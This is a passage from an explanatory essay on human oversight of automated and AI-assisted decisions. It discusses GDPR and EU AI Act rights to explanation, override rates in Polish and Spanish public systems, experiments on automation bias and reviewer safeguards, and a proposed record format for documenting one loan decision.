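In a second version, a loan officer reads the score together with Anna's bank statements. This bank refuses only 55 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and it refuses Anna because the officer thinks her income is too irregular. The score probably no longer determines the outcome, so the agency has not made a decision, and the bank's refusal was not solely automated. Anna can still obtain the data that the agency holds and have the phone bill corrected. But Article 22 does not help her find out that the officer was worried about her income, so she might apply again with a corrected score and not understand why she is refused a second time.

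She therefore has fewer rights to an explanation in the version where a person exercised judgement, although there is more to explain in that version. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, partly fills this gap for consumer loans. It lets consumers ask the lender for an explanation and a review whenever automated processing played a part in assessing their creditworthiness. It does not cover, for example, job applications or welfare benefits.

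### Oversight and explanation in the AI Act

The strictest rules in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems, including many that only advise people, so they are not limited to decisions that are "solely" automated. Annex III of the act lists the areas concerned, including credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement.

Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, decide not to use it, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

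Article 14 names automation bias, and laws rarely name a psychological effect. But the engine fire experiment and the test of the COMPAS warnings suggest that making people aware of the bias does little to reduce it. A supplier can comply by showing overseers a training slide about automation bias, without finding out whether they resist it. Article 14 would do more if it required suppliers to show how often overseers catch a wrong output.

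Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months and report serious incidents. If a system listed in Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is in use. A European agency that hid a model from its own reviewers, as the UK's Department for Work and Pensions does, could have difficulty showing that it met the oversight requirement, since the reviewers could hardly oversee a model they did not know about.

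Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision about them is based on a high-risk system's output. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. In the second version of Anna's case, the bank would have to tell her about both the score and the officer's doubts. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 therefore covers both the model and the person. The explanation would still give only a stated reason, and the officer may be wrong about what influenced her decision.

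### What applies in December 2026

Most of these AI Act duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The main reasons it gives are delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the new dates.

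| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22, as the CJEU interprets them | In force |
| AI Act Article 4, on staff knowledge of AI | In force, in a weaker form |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26, for Annex III uses such as credit scoring | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
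| AI Act Article 86 | Formally in force, with no practical effect yet |

The omnibus did not change the starting date of Article 86, which belongs to a different chapter of the act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, an unofficial copy of the text, gives that date as 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to national officials about the original proposal, explained that such duties may already apply on paper but bind nobody, because no system yet counts as high-risk. The final regulation postpones the same sections, so the same reasoning applies. If Anna cited Article 86 this month, the bank could reply that the article does not bind it yet.

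Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer, because the act applies to systems already in use on the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that introduces a scoring model in 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could keep using it without the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

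The omnibus also weakened the duty on staff knowledge. Organisations previously had to ensure a sufficient level of what the act calls AI literacy. Now they must "take measures to support" it, but they need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. Until Article 26 takes effect, the weaker duty gives little assurance that a loan officer will know enough to judge when a score is wrong.

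### How often reviewers change the result

All these rules assume that reviewers sometimes disagree with the machine. In two well-known European systems they rarely did.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a publication on technology and human rights, staff interviewed each person at a computer, which scored every piece of information from 0 to 8 and calculated a profile from the total. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that about a third of the unemployed were assigned to the group that supposedly lacked "employment potential". This excluded them from most employment programmes, and they could not appeal.

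The computer was supposed to advise clerks, who would make the decision. Clerks changed the profile in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to the most commonly quoted source, a 2015 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Poland's human rights commissioner complained to the Constitutional Tribunal that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. The tribunal found that the system violated data protection standards, and the government then withdrew it.

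VioGén is a Spanish police system for cases of violence by a partner or former partner. Officers fill in a questionnaire after a woman reports an attack, and the system calculates the risk of another attack, which helps determine how much protection she receives. Officers can change the result, but in a 2022 audit carried out without the interior ministry's cooperation, the Spanish group Eticas reported that they kept it in 95 per cent of cases. That figure predates VioGén 2, a revised version that the ministry introduced in 2025.

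Such numbers do not prove rubber-stamping, although critics often cite them as proof. If VioGén put 5 per cent of women in the wrong category and officers corrected exactly those cases, they would keep the result 95 per cent of the time and make no mistakes. If it put 20 per cent in the wrong category, officers who kept 95 per cent of the results would miss at least three quarters of the errors. Only an independent measure of the errors could distinguish these situations, because the agreement rate is the same in both. The rules can also increase the agreement rate, since officers who may raise a risk level but not lower it will appear to agree with every result they think is too high.

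The Polish figure is harder to defend, because changing six results in a thousand would be consistent with careful review only if the tool was almost never wrong, and the clerks did not think that highly of it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Like the Greek teachers, the clerks apparently accepted results they did not believe in.

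Even so, the clerks used more judgement than the figure suggests. According to HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, many clerks let the computer decide, others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. A clerk could adjust the profile without overriding it, because she typed in the interview answers. If a man said he might be willing to move for work, she could record a yes or a no, then accept the profile the computer produced. The database would show perfect agreement, although she had largely chosen the result herself. This is judgement opacity at the input stage, which override statistics cannot detect.

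### The objection that oversight rules protect bad tools

Some scholars think oversight rules do more harm than good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world and identifies three approaches. Twenty of the policies restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Others state that officials remain free to disagree with the algorithm, and the most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement.

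Green argues that all three rest on an assumption few lawmakers have tested, which is that people can reliably do what the policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Most research suggests that they can't. The policies also make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of its tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. In the Loomis case, the judge's account of his own reasoning similarly kept COMPAS from being reviewed more closely.

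He proposes institutional oversight before an agency uses an algorithm. The agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would need evidence that they could do the job and that the algorithm improved their decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not start using the algorithm until it had approval. He does not want governments to leave decisions to algorithms or to ban algorithms altogether.

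This would have been a serious test for the Dutch benefits model, whose reviewers did not know why it had selected a case. It might not work as a routine, since public consultations can also become formalities and few citizens will read a technical report about a scoring tool. The proposal also covers only governments, so it would have to be changed to apply to SCHUFA or Anna's bank.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price make a related criticism, that lawmakers often require a human without saying what the human is for. That person might be there to correct errors, give reasons, treat the applicant with dignity, take responsibility or slow the process down. These roles need different skills and working conditions, and they can conflict. A loan officer who is there to catch errors needs time and access to the original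 records, whereas one who is there to explain refusals needs to talk to applicants and understand the score. If the bank tells her only to "review" 60 applications a day, she may do neither well, and customers will still blame her.

Crootof and her co-authors also reject the idea that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. They argue that the combination is a new system with its own ways of failing, such as a badly timed handover. They want lawmakers to state the person's role and then regulate the conditions needed to perform it. Article 26 partly does this by requiring competence, training, authority and support, but it does not require enough time.

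There is still a good case for keeping oversight rules. Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is true of reliable oversight, but people sometimes succeed, as the Allegheny County screeners and the better bail judges did. Abolishing the duty to have a human reviewer would not improve the tools, and it would remove the only people who can act on facts the model lacks.

The SCHUFA judgment is also evidence that a person's final approval does not always exempt an algorithm from the rules on automated decisions. The bank made the final decision in that case, but the court treated the score itself as an automated decision because it had almost always determined the outcome. Courts can apply the same reasoning elsewhere if organisations keep records that show how much their reviewers contribute.

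Approving a model in advance also cannot replace human review of individual cases. A public body could examine the credit agency's model, find that unpaid bills predict unpaid loans, and rightly approve it, but it would not discover that Anna's phone bill belonged to someone else. To have that error corrected, she needs a person who will look at her file and has the authority to change the result.

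## Working conditions that keep assisted decisions understandable

A reviewer with the authority to correct an error like the one in Anna's credit file may still approve the result without checking it. Organisations can make this less likely by changing how reviewers work. Researchers have tested some of these changes in randomised experiments, while others are only recommendations. Most of the tests counted how often people accepted wrong advice, and a change can reduce that number without making it easier to find out why someone decided as they did.

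### Accountability and training

In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used their flight task to test accountability. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. People who expect to defend an answer have an incentive to look at the gauge before pressing the button, which makes them more likely to have a real reason to give. Accountability may therefore reduce judgement opacity indirectly.

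Accountability did not work as well with professionals. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing it on airline pilots made no significant difference to their performance, perhaps because pilots already feel responsible for their aircraft. Accountability is also hard to impose where nobody knows the right answer, and it can distort decisions where only some errors come to light. For example, a judge who has to answer only for released defendants who commit crimes can avoid trouble by releasing fewer people.

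Skitka also tested training. Students given ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 out of six wrong directives. Those told they must verify every directive followed 3.31. A third group, who also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them, followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen had no effect, and none of these measures reduced omission errors.

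This finding is more encouraging for the AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of automation bias than the test of the COMPAS warnings was. But even the best-trained students followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives. They also flew straight after the training, so the benefit may not last.

An organisation could go further and train staff on cases where its own model failed. Allegheny County, for example, could show new screeners several families with long histories and falsely low scores. This would reduce the opacity that matters most to a screener, which is not knowing when the model goes wrong. However, there is less evidence for this kind of training. The radiologists who studied 50 examples of an AI's output still combined its predictions badly with their own. A list of known failures also goes out of date whenever developers retrain the model.

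### Deciding before the advice appears

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people pause. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some participants had no help, and some immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestion with an explanation. The others had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it.

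People who had to pause accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, but they still accepted some that made their answers worse than they would have been without help. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an organisation that lets its staff choose their screens may lose the benefit. The pauses were more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort than to those who don't.

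Deciding first also reduces judgement opacity directly, because it leaves a record of the person's initial judgement. Suppose a benefit officer puts the chance of fraud at 30 per cent, sees a model score of 70 and settles on 60. By the formula for the weight of advice, she gave the model's estimate a weight of (60 − 30)/(70 − 30) = 0.75. A supervisor could learn little from one such case, but a few hundred could be enough to tell whether the officer gives the model more weight for some kinds of claimants than for others.

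Asking people to record their own judgment before they see a recommendation preserves what they first thought, but does less to keep the recommendation from swaying their decision. Analysts in the farming trial often gave up preferences they had already stated. The practice also takes time. An officer who handles 60 applications a day would spend half an hour on 30-second pauses, and considerably more if she assessed every case fully before seeing the score. She may also not take her first answer seriously if she knows she can revise it.

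### Written reasons for accepting advice

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested whether people judge advice better when they have to write down why they accept or reject it. Students on an American data science course wrote a short research proposal, and the language model GPT-4.1 suggested eight changes to each one. The researchers instructed the model to make four of the suggestions flawed. For example, one cited an invented theory with fake references, and another recommended an irrelevant data source. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another group of 64 also had to give a brief reason each time.

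| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time taken by students who did not accept all eight | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |

The students who gave reasons became more selective but not more suspicious overall, since they accepted sound suggestions at least as often. Extra clicks alone did not help. In a third group, students could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32 per cent accepted them all, about the same share as in the group that had to decide on each suggestion separately. Tao and colleagues cannot tell whether the benefit came from giving reasons or from spending more time.

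Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce. If only 5 in 100 were flawed and people behaved the same way, written reasons would prevent about one bad acceptance per 100 suggestions and add about 37 minutes. That could easily be worthwhile for decisions about children's safety, but probably not for minor edits to a report.

Many of the reasons were poor. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "stronger evidence" or "worth adding". Of those who rejected the invented theory, 24 wrote that it contradicted their hypothesis or had nothing to do with it, and 18 of these gave no other reason. Only 14 students mentioned a factual problem. The requirement therefore improved the decisions more than the record. Someone reading the answers would often learn that a student found the theory unhelpful, but not that the theory did not exist.

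### Checking recorded reasons against other evidence

An organisation may ask for reasons only when staff override the model. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, raise the possibility of a formal approval process for overrides, though they describe their design ideas as untested. Extra requirements for overrides could make agreement the easy option, as it already was for some screeners in Allegheny County. A rule that covers only overrides also leaves no explanation in the files where staff agreed. An organisation could instead require reasons for all overrides and for a random sample of agreements, which would take less work than explaining every decision.

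Any recorded reason can be a rationalisation, because an officer may decide on a hunch and then look for something to write on the form. The reason may still be true, even if it didn't lead to the decision.

Suppose a housing grants officer at the council writes "landlord confirmed address" whenever she overturns a flag. An auditor finds 50 flagged files that contain such a confirmation, but she overturned the flag in only 20 of them. If the confirmation were her whole reason, she would have overturned nearly all 50. The auditor then sorts the files by district and finds that she overturned 18 of 20 flags in the north of the city but only 2 of 30 in the south. Her stated reason was accurate each time, but it left out whatever made her treat the two districts differently.

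That might be prejudice, or she might know that a landlord in the south forges letters. To find out, the auditor could ask her about the southern files and then give her test files that are identical except for the address. The auditor can also compare her final reason with the view she recorded before seeing the score, and with the log of documents she opened. The council could measure the score's influence by hiding it in a random selection of cases and comparing the decisions. These checks can expose a general habit, but they cannot prove why she decided a particular case as she did.

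### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

All of these measures take time, which is hard to justify if the reviewer adds nothing. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

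The result depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One experiment showed both patterns, using the same design for two tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. For identifying birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 per cent.

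Someone who followed the AI on a random 78 per cent of the hotel reviews, and their own judgement on the rest, would also have been right 69 per cent of the time. Choosing at random between the AI and their own judgement could not have got participants to 90 per cent on the birds, so they must have had some sense of when to follow the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

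Whether the AI explained its recommendations or stated its confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In decision tasks, the combination did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.27). It may have done slightly better when people created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19, not statistically significant). Results varied widely, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace.

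*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to this meta-analysis, again found that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is lower than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, so the losses have not necessarily grown. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), by contrast, people who answered questions with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and they improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. GPT-4o is an old model, and people may have less to add to a current one.

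Himmelreich (2026) argues more radically in *Humans Out of the Loop* that people should commit in advance to following AI advice, because they mistake difficult cases for easy ones and therefore follow the advice least when it would help most. Such a commitment would remove judgement opacity, since nobody would be weighing the output against anything else. But it would also leave nobody to discover that Anna's phone bill belonged to a previous tenant. The commitment should at least have an exception for when someone can show that the model's data are wrong.

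Organisations can also combine separate answers from people and machines. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different mistakes. If a fixed rule combines the answers, anyone who knows the rule can see how much each answer counted, but the rule does not explain why each person or model gave that answer. The most accurate groups also needed several people and several models.

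### Feedback on outcomes

People may need to see how their decisions turn out before they can learn when to trust a model. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most of the research gave participants no such feedback. Studies that gave feedback reported somewhat better results for people and AI together. Explanations were associated with gains when participants also received feedback, and with losses when they did not.

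This makes sense, because explanations are more useful to people who have learned which ones tend to accompany mistakes. But the studies being compared also differed in other ways, so the feedback may not have caused the gains. A randomised experiment that varied both feedback and explanations would be a better test.

Feedback is harder to provide in an office than in an experiment. A bank that refuses a loan, like a court that jails a defendant, never learns what would have happened otherwise. A loan officer who refuses too many applicants could therefore get excellent feedback. Outcomes may also take years to appear. A benefits agency could avoid some of these problems by having a second team investigate a random sample of cases, including those that staff had dismissed. It would have to pay for the extra work, and some honest claimants would face another check.

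### Why public agencies chose simpler models

Other measures change the model or the organisation around the reviewer. In late 2016, Michael Veale of University College London interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries. He reports in *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* that staff at two tax agencies could have built neural networks but often chose simpler methods. The head of analytics at one agency found that colleagues accepted a system more readily when they were told how it worked. The lead analyst at the other valued transparency when an official had to explain a decision to a taxpayer or defend it before a tribunal.

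A contractor who built a risk score for gang members started with 18,000 variables and reduced them to eight. The contractor and the police had agreed beforehand that about 75 per cent accuracy would be enough, so the team could stop adding complexity once it reached that level. Agreeing on a target like this is a practical way to reduce model opacity, though it gives up whatever accuracy a larger model would have added. But some of the agencies' "simpler" models were random forests, which combine many decision trees and can be hard to follow. The interviews cover why agencies made these choices, but not whether they led to better decisions.

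One of the tax agencies told its auditors what the model predicted about a business, such as bankruptcy within six months, but deliberately withheld the individual risk indicators because it feared that auditors would investigate those instead of the business. That concern is a better argument for secrecy than the Dutch benefits department had, because auditors' findings become the data for the next model. If auditors examine only what the model flags, the next model will learn mostly from earlier predictions. The agency could limit this risk and still inform its auditors by showing them the indicators after they had recorded a first view.

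Even a simple model can be hard to explain without knowing the history behind its data. After a tip-off, one police department investigated human trafficking at car washes, which it had rarely done before. Its model then predicted trafficking only at car washes. Anyone could have seen this pattern in a list of the model's weights, but explaining it required knowing about the tip-off.

### Where discretion collects

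Rules and models often move discretion to another part of the organisation instead of removing it. Pääkkönen and colleagues take this idea from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who described a French industrial monopoly in a 1964 book. Strict rules covered nearly everything in the monopoly's factories except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they gained considerable power over how and when production resumed.

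Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that people gain discretion over an algorithm wherever its operation remains uncertain. When Los Angeles automated the allocation of housing to homeless people, an algorithm ranked the applicants, but the staff who recorded their questionnaire answers differed in how they interpreted them. The Polish job centre clerks who chose how to enter an unemployed person's answers had the same kind of discretion. An organisation that records only the final decision will miss this discretion. Pääkkönen and colleagues suggest recording who entered the data, so that analysts can look for systematic differences between staff. This would take little effort, though they have not tested it.

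In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) conclude that staff who change only 1 per cent of decisions can obscure the values that their leaders intended. They simulated an organisation whose leaders choose a model and whose staff can change its recommendations. Using a standard dataset on 506 areas around Boston, the model predicted whether house prices were above the median, with penalties if its decisions depended on an area's share of Black residents or its property tax rate. The sizes of the penalties represented the leaders' values. A wide range of other penalty sizes produced the same decisions in at least 99 per cent of cases.

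The same result could mean that the choice of values hardly mattered, since it changed so few decisions. The right reading depends on who is affected by the changed decisions. Suppose an agency approves grants for 10,000 applicants and its staff override 100 of those approvals. If all 100 applicants are from a minority of 500 people, the approval rate for that minority falls by 20 percentage points, although the override rate is only 1 per cent.

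In another simulation, staff corrected recommendations to match actual house prices. Each correction was accurate, but the results became less fair overall as corrections accumulated, because the prices reflected existing inequality. In a test of overall fairness, the models were only 45 to 55 per cent accurate on new cases, about as good as guessing. The simulations therefore show that such effects are possible, but do not measure how large they are in real agencies.

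Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend reviewing the reasons given by staff who often override the model, and showing staff running totals of everyone's decisions. The first measure would miss the 100 overrides in the grant example if many officers had made one or two each. Running totals could reveal these overrides if the agency broke the totals down by group.

### Oversight as a matter of relations among people

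Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends less on one person's relationship with a machine than on relationships among people, including the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people its decisions affect. Professionals develop much of their expertise by working with others, and Banks expects AI to weaken this collaboration. A caseworker who receives a precise score may no longer ask a colleague for a second opinion, and one who gets used to an agreeable chatbot may become less willing to hear criticism.

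Banks does not test this theory, but it fits earlier cases such as that of the Dutch police, whose data scientists rarely met the intelligence officers. Better contact would mainly reduce organisational opacity, because it would bring together people who each understand a different part of the decision.

Pairs of students in the flight simulator did no better than students working alone, so adding people is not enough by itself. The recorded discussions in Douglas County preserved far more of the teams' reasoning than a form would have, but each one took up several caseworkers' time. An agency might therefore reserve such meetings for difficult or serious cases.

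### A minimum record of one decision

A later reader needs enough information to follow a decision from the data to the outcome. Suppose Anna's bank required its loan officers to record a view before seeing the credit score. The record of her refused loan might look like this:

| Entry | Anna's case | Opacity it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Data the model used, with sources and dates | Income, address, banking history and an unpaid phone bill reported in January | Model |
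| Model version, points and threshold | Version 7; 12 points lost for the phone bill; pass mark 60 | Model |
| The officer's view before seeing the score | "Refuse, income too irregular", at 10.09 | Judgement |
| What the officer then saw | A score of 48, without the points behind it, at 10.14 | Judgement |
| Other information and help | Six months of bank statements; no colleague or AI assistant | Judgement |
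| Decision, reason and what would have changed it | Refused; "would approve after a year of steady income" | Judgement |
| Who approved it and what the applicant was told | No approval needed; letter to Anna mentions only the score | Organisational |
| Later corrections and outcome | Phone bill removed in May; score now 60 | Organisational |

The record shows that correcting the phone bill would probably not have got Anna the loan, because the officer had decided to refuse it before seeing the score. It also shows that the bank's letter gave her the wrong reason. If the record had left out the officer's earlier view, a reader might have concluded that the faulty score caused the refusal. An auditor can also test the statement about steady income by looking at how the officer treats applicants who meet that condition.

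Nobody has tested this set of entries. Software could fill in about half of them, but the officer would need a few extra minutes for the rest. The bank would have to store more sensitive information about its customers and keep the record for as long as someone might challenge the decision, which could be longer than the six months the AI Act will require for automatic logs. The officer's first view may reflect years of seeing which applicants receive low scores, and no record of a single case would reveal that. If the bank refuses to show Anna the file, she will still think the phone bill was the reason.
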